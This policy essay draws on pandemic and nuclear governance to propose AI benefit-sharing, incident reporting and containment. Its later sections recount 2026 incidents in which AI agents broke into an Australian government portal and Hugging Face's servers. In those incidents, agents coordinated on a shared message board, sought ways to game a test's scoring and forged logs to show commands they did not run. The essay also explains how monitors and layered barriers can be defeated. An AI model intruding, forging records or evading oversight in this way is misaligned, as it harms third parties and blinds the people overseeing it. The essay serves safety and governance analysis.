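The details are meant to go in an annex that negotiators have not yet finished. They missed their first deadline, in May 2026. In September they were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). A ninth round ended on 13 November without a final text, though WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports progress and a new target of May 2027. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds, in January, February and March.

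Countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until the WHO's members adopt the annex, so this bargain is still untested. The US, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, says it left the WHO in January 2026. The system may therefore depend on whether American companies choose to take part.

A country where a new virus appears has samples that vaccine makers urgently need. Most countries have nothing comparable to offer AI developers. They do have customers, and critics of the nuclear model note in AI Frontiers that companies profit from making their models widely available. But developers can easily do without one small market, so poorer states would have more influence if they negotiated together, as members of the African Group do.

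### Two bargains for AI

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that member states regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI and restrict supplies to non-members. The US and its allies could start the plan because they account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most states that accepted the rules could join. A central body would set standards and send inspectors, and members would also review each other. A state that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models.

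Recipients could choose cheaper access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training for local experts, or cash. O'Keefe wants poorer states to help design the package from the beginning, partly because many of them feel that the IAEA's aid programmes fell short. He also admits that nobody yet knows what an attractive and just package would contain, or who would reliably pay for it.

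He also has a strategic motive, since he wants the US to offer an alternative to China's development projects. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, similarly recommends giving other countries access to useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing and prefer the US as a partner. Such offers may win allies, but China is unlikely to see a scheme built around them as neutral. O'Keefe concedes that Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened if China succeeded in making its own advanced chips and could not join.

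Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe a regime they call NPT+, which has three parts:

1. Only a few powers develop the technology.
2. Those powers agree on norms for using it.
3. Everyone else receives economic compensation, perhaps including access to models through an API, a connection that lets people use a model without holding its weights.

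Under NPT+, the leading powers could continue their work, so they would not have to admit intrusive inspectors. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this the only multilateral option with a strong precedent among powerful military technologies. They find no clear case of major powers limiting the development of such a technology without having a substitute. But they doubt that NPT+ would work as well for AI as it did for nuclear weapons, and they leave open whether verified limits or an international monopoly, as in the plan of 1946, would be better.

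NPT+ could reduce misuse by keeping dangerous models from spreading to more people. It would do little about loss of control inside a leading company, because only its norms would restrain the leading powers, and those norms resemble the NPT's weakest promise. Chips for Peace would address this risk better, since its members would have to regulate their own developers. It still relies on governments to do so in good faith, which O'Keefe expects to be harder if they start building frontier models themselves.

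### One agency for promotion and restraint

The IAEA has a dual mandate to apply safeguards and to help states use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and energy. Law and Ho examined this combination in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* According to Hatz, they stress that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material and advise against copying any single institution.

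A dual mandate to promote and oversee nuclear technology gives states that don't want a bomb a reason to join and pay attention, but it also creates a conflict of interest. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after critics complained that promotion was weakening its safety rules. The IAEA faces less of this conflict because national regulators license power stations. An AI agency could likewise leave licensing to governments. AI also needs much less promotion than nuclear power did, because companies already sell it widely, so the agency could concentrate its aid on people those companies have little reason to serve.

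UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed raising about $3 billion for a fund that would give developing countries AI skills, data and affordable computing power. That is at most a tenth of what OpenAI alone was seeking from investors in September 2026. The fund would not require recipients to accept any limits, so it could narrow the gap between countries but would give them no new reason to keep an agreement. Governments could change this by offering larger payments to states that accept safety rules, though that might turn ordinary development aid into a means of pressure on poorer states.

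### Fixed inequality or spreading danger

Critics say that clubs such as Chips for Peace and NPT+ would permanently divide the world into states that have the technology and states that do not. Hatz notes that the nuclear regime attracts the same complaint. The NPT did make its division permanent, because it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a bomb before 1967, so India can never qualify. An AI club could admit any state that met its safety rules, but a member without chips or developers would still have to buy from those that had them.

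The club should be compared with the world that would exist without it. O'Keefe expects the first countries to develop advanced AI to take an outsized share of the gains, and a club that redistributed some of those gains could leave other countries better off. But limits on open models would hurt countries that now download good models for free. A club that took those models away would have to replace them before it could claim to reduce inequality.

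The opposite complaint is that sharing AI spreads the danger. The nuclear record partly supports this, with India's 1974 test as one example and Iran as another. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the US supplied Iran with a research reactor that started up in 1967. In 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20%, saying it needed the fuel for that reactor.

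O'Keefe worries that a state might take shared chips or model weights and then leave the agreement. Suppose that a member state gives up opportunities worth 2 a year and receives AI services worth 3. If it leaves, it regains 2 but loses 3, so it has a reason to stay. If it instead receives a data centre that produces the same services, and can keep it after leaving, it regains 2 and loses nothing until the chips wear out. Continuous benefits therefore give states more reason to stay than equipment handed over at the start.

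### Helping a rival to be safe

States can also share safety methods, even with an enemy. In the early 1960s the US let the Soviet Union know about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The US lost little by this because the locks don't make a weapon more powerful. In the 1990s American and Chinese weapons laboratories exchanged visits and ideas on securing nuclear material, but the programme ended amid accusations of Chinese spying.

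Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) compares cases in which the US cooperated, or failed to cooperate, with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. According to Hatz, Ding identifies the complexity of the technology and mutual trust as the important conditions for cooperation. Experts have to work together closely on complex systems, and each side risks revealing secrets about its weapons.

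The same distinction could guide cooperation on AI. An American company can warn a Chinese one that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and publish a better way to test them. It would have much more difficulty helping to install a control system that depends on the details of the other company's model. Some safety methods also make models more useful. Simple tests and warnings about accidents are therefore the safest things for rivals to exchange first.

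### What states can share

The possible benefits differ in how much dangerous capability goes with them and in whether the supplier can stop providing them:

| Benefit | Can the supplier stop it? | Danger passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines, forecasts and other products made with AI | Yes, for future deliveries | Usually little |
| Repairs for software flaws | Only for new repairs | Little, if users install them quickly |
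| Access to a model through an API | Yes, at once | Some misuse, and answers that can train a rival model |
| Money | Yes, for future payments | Depends on what the recipient buys |
| Chips in the recipient's country | Only if the chips have reliable built-in limits | Ability to train or run other models |
| Frontier model weights | No | The whole capability |

States can share the products of AI, software repairs, and supervised API access without handing over a frontier model. They can also share small models for tasks such as translation or identifying crop diseases, provided testers find no dangerous abilities in them. A supplier would still have to watch for customers who use an API to plan attacks or collect answers in bulk.

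Recipients have good reason to dislike the safest options in the third column, because a supplier that can cut off a rule-breaker can also cut off a government it dislikes. The same problem has arisen with reactor fuel. A country that fears an embargo may want its own enrichment plant, which it could also use for bombs. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. Members can draw on it if they meet the agency's safeguards conditions and have lost their normal supply for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial.

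A similar reserve for AI could consist of data centres in several countries that would run models for any member whose supplier had cut it off for political reasons. Members would get a dependable service without holding the models' weights. But the reserve's operators would need a copy of the weights and would have to guard it as well as the developer guards its own.

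## Early warning and the duty to report

States can also share warnings, which take little effort to send and are most useful when a danger grows quickly. If infections in an epidemic double every three days, 100 cases become 102,400 in thirty days. A government that waits a week to report an outbreak leaves other countries facing one about five times as large, and a one-day delay adds about 26%. These figures apply only to the early weeks, because growth slows once people avoid each other or become immune.

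### What the International Health Regulations require

The International Health Regulations apply to 196 states, according to the WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). An annex contains a flow chart, called the decision instrument, that tells officials which events to report. Smallpox, polio from wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza always require a report. For other events, officials answer four questions:

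1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and then 24 hours to notify the WHO, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. An outbreak that doubles every three days can therefore double by the time the WHO is notified, even if the authorities meet both deadlines.

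Each state must also have a National IHR Focal Point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. The WHO can follow up news reports or tips from scientists without waiting for this office to call. It can ask the government to confirm them, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other states.

After consulting a committee of experts, the WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which is an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The declaration comes with recommendations to states, but these are not binding.

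In 2024 the WHO's members added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which the WHO has been able to declare since September 2025. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) lists the threat of spread across borders and the threat to health systems' capacity among the conditions for declaring one. The new level lets the WHO distinguish a looming pandemic from a smaller emergency, but the WHO still cannot order governments to act.

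The US started this reform (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*). It then formally rejected the amendments and is not bound by them, according to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries. Its legal position under the older rules is less clear now that it has left the WHO. American health officials can still warn other countries directly, but the WHO has lost its largest funder and a close working relationship with one of the world's strongest disease-control agencies. Whether the US gives warning will depend more on the goodwill of the government in power.

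### Late notice in the COVID-19 pandemic

On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked for confirmation the next day, and China sent details of 44 cases on 3 January. The WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and was divided over whether to declare an emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January.

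An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, reviewed these events for the WHO's members in 2021. It concluded that the WHO could have declared an emergency by 22 January. With a doubling time of three days, cases would have grown about sixfold in the eight days that followed. But the panel found that most countries wasted February waiting to see what would happen, even though they had the warning by then.

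The panel also found that health officials see mainly disadvantages in drawing attention to an outbreak, because other countries may respond with travel and trade bans. South Africa's experience supports this. It reported the Omicron variant to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had stopped flights from southern Africa, though the variant was already spreading elsewhere. The prospect of a travel ban gives a government a reason not to report an outbreak, even though the decision instrument treats it as a reason to notify.

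### Chernobyl and the radiation monitors

The Soviet government said nothing in public for more than two days after the reactor explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, workers at a Swedish power station over 1,000 kilometres away found radioactive particles on a colleague's shoes. Swedish diplomats questioned the Soviet government, which admitted the accident that evening.

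Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries at risk if an accident may send significant radiation across its border. The convention sets no deadline in hours, but it lists what the message should contain, including the time, place and cause of the accident, the radioactive materials released and the weather. A government that receives this information knows how to protect people by handing out iodine tablets, testing milk and telling people to stay indoors.

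A government that hides a large radioactive release can also expect its neighbours to detect it, though it may still refuse to admit it. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility.

### An AI agent on an Australian government portal

In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. This happened on 18 June in the US (19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare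 breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The news nevertheless took three months to reach the prime minister's office. The table uses Australian dates and supposes that a law had given OpenAI 24 hours to report the breach after learning of it:

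| Interval | Length | Effect of a 24-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | 54 days | None |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency that runs the portal (10 September) | 29 days | Reduced to one day |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | None, unless the rule also named a contact |

The rule would have cut the total from 92 days to 64. The agency could have fixed the vulnerability in mid-August and checked whether anyone else had used it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that early evidence suggested no broader compromise of the network, so the extra 28 days probably did little damage in this case.

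The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, a search it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If it had noticed the breach at once, it would have had a few weeks' warning that its agents might break into other people's systems. No reporting deadline could have provided that warning, because the deadline is counted from when the company learns of a breach.

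The last nine days were partly the Australian government's fault. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first looked at the message about 36 hours later. They did not confirm the security hole until 15 September. The International Health Regulations address this problem with national contact offices, and governments could set up the same arrangement for AI without waiting for a treaty.

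### Which AI events developers must report

Some developers already have a legal duty to report incidents:

| Law | Deadline for a first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
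| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office, or in the 24-hour case a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | A state office |

The EU law requires only that companies report "without undue delay". The deadlines in days come from the code, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the law.

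These laws might not have covered the Australian breach even if it had happened in the EU or California. California's definition includes cases where loss of control causes death or injury, or where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The agent hurt nobody, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it deceived OpenAI. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, so it might not cover a minor intrusion.

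The event is more clearly reportable under the four questions from the International Health Regulations, where two yeses are enough for a report. The impact was not serious, but the event was unusual, and an agent that had already crossed one border electronically could easily cross another. Public health officials learned to report strange events before they become serious, because the best time to act has passed once many people are ill. A law on AI incidents could adopt the same principle and cover near misses.

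A broad definition would produce many more reports, though. If one in a million agent runs includes an action that nobody intended, a company that reviews a billion runs has 1,000 events to assess. Developers could report serious or novel events individually and send regular counts of the rest, as doctors do with common infections.

In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. They include considering mandatory reporting with a deadline and exploring legal protection for people who report incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government plans legislation for 2027 and a regulator that can impose penalties, but it has not settled the reporting deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that companies currently decide for themselves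 whether to report. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

The reporting deadline may need to be very short. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected software flaw and now take about 10 hours (HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). If that is typical, a 24-hour limit is too long for a flaw that attackers also know about. A company could meet a limit of a few hours by sending a short first warning and adding details later.

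### Who should tell whom, and what they could do

Under the health and nuclear rules, governments notify an international body or each other. For a breach like the one in Australia, this would be slow, because OpenAI would have to tell an American agency, which would then tell the Australian government. It would be better for the developer to warn the owner of the affected system directly and copy in both governments. The governments could then warn other countries and other developers, whose models may have the same tendency.

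A report is useful only if the recipient can act on it:

- After a break-in, the owner can close the hole and search its records for other intruders.
- If a model has learned to evade monitoring, other developers can check whether theirs do the same.
- If somebody steals model weights, nobody can get every copy back, but likely targets can strengthen their defences.
- If an agent is still active, a regulator can order the developer to shut it down, provided the law gives it that power.

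Unlike a warning about an approaching radioactive cloud, some of these warnings would also help attackers, because a description of an unrepaired security flaw shows readers how to break in. Governments would have to restrict who sees such a warning until the owner has repaired the system.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed a common format for AI incident reports in 2025, covering 29 kinds of information. It also distinguishes incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. A common format would make it easier to spot the same fault in several countries. But the format creates no duty to report, and a database of harms already covered in the news gives little early warning.

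### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials have discussed an emergency line for AI since 2023. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Interest revived in 2026 after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

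On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for incidents, and China confirmed it the next day. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

By mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).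 His reported remarks included no further details of the channel.

Experts differ on what should trigger an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests an alert whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the Australian one would meet only Triolo's test. Chan's test would be easier for two rivals to accept, but it would exclude the minor incidents that could warn them of a major one.

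Triolo also points out that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, since they can't pass on information they don't have. The US has no general federal requirement for AI developers to report such incidents, so the government might learn of one from the news.

Governments can set up a channel first and agree later on what to report, as the US and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. They set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. A hotline still depends on both sides answering. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

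An AI alert would also be harder to believe than a report of a reactor accident. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the US might call the break-in an accident, but a government could say the same after a deliberate attack. China would want to see the agent's instructions and records, which the developer would be reluctant to show to a rival state. The two governments could agree in advance on a small set of evidence to share, such as the time of the incident, the addresses of the computers involved and proof that the agent had stopped.

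### Evidence that only the developer holds

Disease causes symptoms that bring people to clinics, where the doctors who examine them usually had no part in causing the outbreak. Clinics miss mild cases and people who cannot afford care, but a large outbreak is hard to hide for long. An intrusion by an AI agent may have no visible effect. The Australian government, for example, did not detect the breach of its portal. The fullest record of such an intrusion is usually in the developer's own files.

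A company is more tempted to hide an incident when discovery is unlikely. Suppose reporting an incident does a company 1 unit of harm through bad publicity and legal trouble, and being caught hiding it does 5. The company then does better on average by staying silent if the chance of discovery is below 20%. A government hiding an epidemic will usually face a much higher chance than that, but an AI company often will not. If legal protection reduced the harm from reporting to 0.25 units, the company would do better by staying silent only if the chance of discovery was below 5%.

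American aviation uses this kind of protection. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the pilot reported within ten days. Protection for AI developers would likewise have to exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, or companies could escape liability for it by reporting quickly.

A reporting duty that starts only when a company learns of an incident also gives companies a reason not to look. The International Health Regulations partly avoid this by requiring states to build the capacity to detect outbreaks as well as to report them. Many poorer states have struggled to pay for that capacity, but frontier AI developers can afford it. A law could require them to keep records of what their agents do, search those records within a fixed number of days and report what they find. If OpenAI had been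 required to search its records within a week and had found the breach, Australia would have learned of it before the end of June under a 24-hour reporting rule.

Regulators would still need a way to check that the search was honest. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do this, but only if their contracts let them report to a government without the company's permission. Employees could too, if the law protected them from dismissal. The owners of websites and data centres could watch for intruders and share what they find, a little like a network of clinics. An agent that leaves few traces would escape them as well.

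## Containing dangerous research and systems that act on their own

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes put more effort into containing them than into early warning, which limits the damage after an escape. AI developers have copied some of these laboratories' rules. In 2023, Anthropic loosely modelled its main safety policy on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use to grade their precautions.

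### Biosafety levels and AI safety levels

American guidelines describe four biosafety levels. A laboratory chooses one by asking how ill an organism makes people, how it spreads and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. Each level adds to the precautions of the one below:

| Level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Open benches, hand-washing, no eating or drinking |
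| 2 | Hepatitis B virus | Limited access, and ventilated cabinets for work that could cause splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Cabinets for all work with the organism, two sets of doors, air that flows inwards |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, an isolated zone, a shower on leaving |

The choice is usually easy, because the staff know which organism is in the vial before they open it.

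Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applied the idea to AI models. When a model reached a threshold of ability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce the next AI Safety Level (ASL), a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft. The policy defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). If the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

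A microbiologist can read what a vial contains on its label, but an AI developer has to train a model before anyone can measure what it can do, and the measurements turned out to be poor. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A longer trial in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and Anthropic says that stronger models become available before such trials end. No single company could put some of the higher safeguards in place alone. RAND says that its strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

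Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, uses the levels only to describe the safeguards on existing models. For future models, the company prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. It also promises to publish regular risk reports, some of which outside experts will review.

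Anthropic's promise to pause is now narrower. It covers models that could roughly replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay for as long as the lead lasts. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can show this, it will delay until it can too. Otherwise, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

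The WHO had already dropped fixed lists in its 2020 laboratory manual, which tells laboratories to assess the risk of each procedure instead of basing precautions on a set biosafety level. But AI developers have less evidence for such assessments, with only a few years of tests compared with microbiologists' decades of recorded infections.

The condition about competitors has no counterpart in biosafety. A laboratory that cannot contain Ebola is not allowed to work on it, even if a rival does. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, careless ones will set the pace of development. This argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse, because an agent that escapes from Anthropic adds to the danger regardless of what other developers do.

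### The Asilomar meeting and its successors

Biologists once paused some of their research regardless of who was ahead. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause cancer. Leading researchers stopped certain experiments, and a committee of American scientists asked the rest of the world to do the same. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2024), reports that university and industrial laboratories everywhere complied.

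In February 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California to decide whether the work could resume. Five of the scientists came from the Soviet Union. The participants agreed to lift the pause and to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. They recommended physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The American government adopted this approach in its guidelines, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared cancers failed to appear.

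Asilomar deserves its reputation as a success, but it took place under unusually good conditions. The pause lasted less than a year. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and no company yet had a product to lose. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, at a time when the Soviet government was secretly developing them.

Scientists tried the same method with CRISPR, a precise gene-editing tool, and it failed. Soon after the tool appeared, they called for a moratorium on making heritable changes to human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him. The work broke Chinese regulations, and he later received a three-year prison sentence. When scientists then proposed a worldwide halt, many leading colleagues called it unhelpful,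 partly because the argument now concerned ethics as well as safety.

Vermeer suggests that the governance of genetic engineering might suit AI that is easy to obtain but very dangerous. His cases better support using it for frontier AI, which is hard to obtain. A professional norm held in 1975, when a small group could watch each other, but failed in 2018, when one determined person could break it with widely available equipment. Frontier developers are also few, though they have far more money at stake than the biologists had. A voluntary pause would probably fail for small models that anyone can download and alter, as the norm did in 2018.

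### Experiments that create the danger

The disputed kind of gain-of-function research makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to predict how flu viruses will behave in people. The natural virus has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. Supporters said the work showed which changes in wild viruses health officials should watch for. Opponents said an escaped virus could start the pandemic the researchers wanted to prevent.

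Such escapes are possible even from good laboratories. In 2004 the SARS virus infected researchers at an institute in Beijing and spread to other people, one of whom died. Researchers dispute how often this would happen with an altered flu virus. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Even at the lower figure, a pandemic that killed ten million people would mean 1,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, and the research would have to save at least that many lives to be worthwhile. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret teams, replied with an estimate many orders of magnitude lower. The American government stopped funding some of this research in 2014, allowed it again in 2017 subject to case-by-case review, and ordered another pause in 2025.

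Tests for dangerous abilities in AI carry a similar risk. To find out how well a model can attack computers, testers switch off the filters that would block its answers, give it hard targets and let it work for a long time. The developer learns from the results which safeguards a released model will need. But the test itself could cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent if the model breaks out.

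Flu researchers may create a virus that would otherwise never have existed, whereas AI testers examine abilities that training has already produced. Cancelling a test would leave those abilities in place and unmeasured. Training is therefore the closer counterpart of the ferret experiments, and the better lesson to take from them is the basic rule of biosafety, that more dangerous work needs stronger containment, rather than a ban on dangerous tests.

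### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI broke that rule in July 2026. It tested models with fewer safeguards than its public products have and without the monitoring it used for many of its other training runs. Monitoring can continue even if testers have to switch off a model's filters to measure its full ability.

The trouble had begun in May, during training. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent whose spreadsheet task depended on online files it could not open. It kept trying and attempted to break into a shared service that supplied agents with software. A few days later, another agent used this service to leave a note asking whether anyone had a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and by the end of the month some had used the service to get onto the internet.

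OpenAI staff noticed parts of this. One team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led security staff to a test in which agents were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI repaired it, which wiped the board, and resumed testing. Within two days the agents had built a new board.

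In the test, ExploitGym, agents must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had worked out within hours how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks, but they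 had read the paper describing the test and inferred that the scoring program would also check how they got the answer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and copied private code and some internal data. OpenAI did not connect its own tests to the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended.

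On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. One model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. The testers had left internet access open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in a barrier that OpenAI had tested.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, avoided both problems by simulating the outside world, including the targets, so that an attack would have no real victims. It tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked, by tampering with software that others would install. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that had played a small part in the Hugging Face attack, did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's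 *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Simulation is a much safer way to run this kind of test if it is realistic enough.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model that had led the attack and locked away its weights. It also paused some training of newer models. Its longer-term changes resemble the layers of protection in a laboratory:

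- **Barriers.** OpenAI is separating risky work from the internet and from its other networks, so that one break-in should not open the way to everything else.
- **Watching.** Monitors must now read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts, in all training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the work.
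- **The agents themselves.** New training rewards agents for stopping when a task is impossible and for distrusting instructions from other agents.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI's third change resembles the weakened bacteria at Asilomar because it is meant to work even if the barriers fail. It is also the least certain of the changes, because no test can show that an agent will stop in every situation it may meet, whereas a biologist can check that a weakened strain dies outside the laboratory.

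The monitoring depends on agents writing down what they are about to do, which they mostly did in July. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but they did not seem interested in altering their chains of thought. OpenAI tries not to train models on the content of their chains of thought, which may be why these remained so revealing. A developer that punished a model for suspicious thoughts might just teach it to stop writing them down.

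### When the contents look for a way out

Uranium stays where people put it, and carbon dioxide moves with the wind. A virus is harder to contain because it copies itself and mutates, and the mutations that help it spread become common. But it cannot plan or study an air filter to find the weak point. An AI agent can pursue a goal, without feelings or malice, in the sense that it tries another route when the first is blocked.

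The agents in July also reasoned about being tested. Some developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts METR studied contained false entries of this kind. These were small trials that METR could recognise, though better forgeries would have been harder to find. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

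Copies of a model can also divide up the work. In July one agent assigned jobs to others, and some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the rest. Cooperation of this kind weakens a basic principle of containment, the use of several barriers. Suppose an agent has to get through three barriers and has a 1% chance of finding a way through each:

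| | Chance that at least one agent gets out |
|---|---|
| One agent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 agents that cannot communicate | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 agents that share what they find | More than 99.9% |

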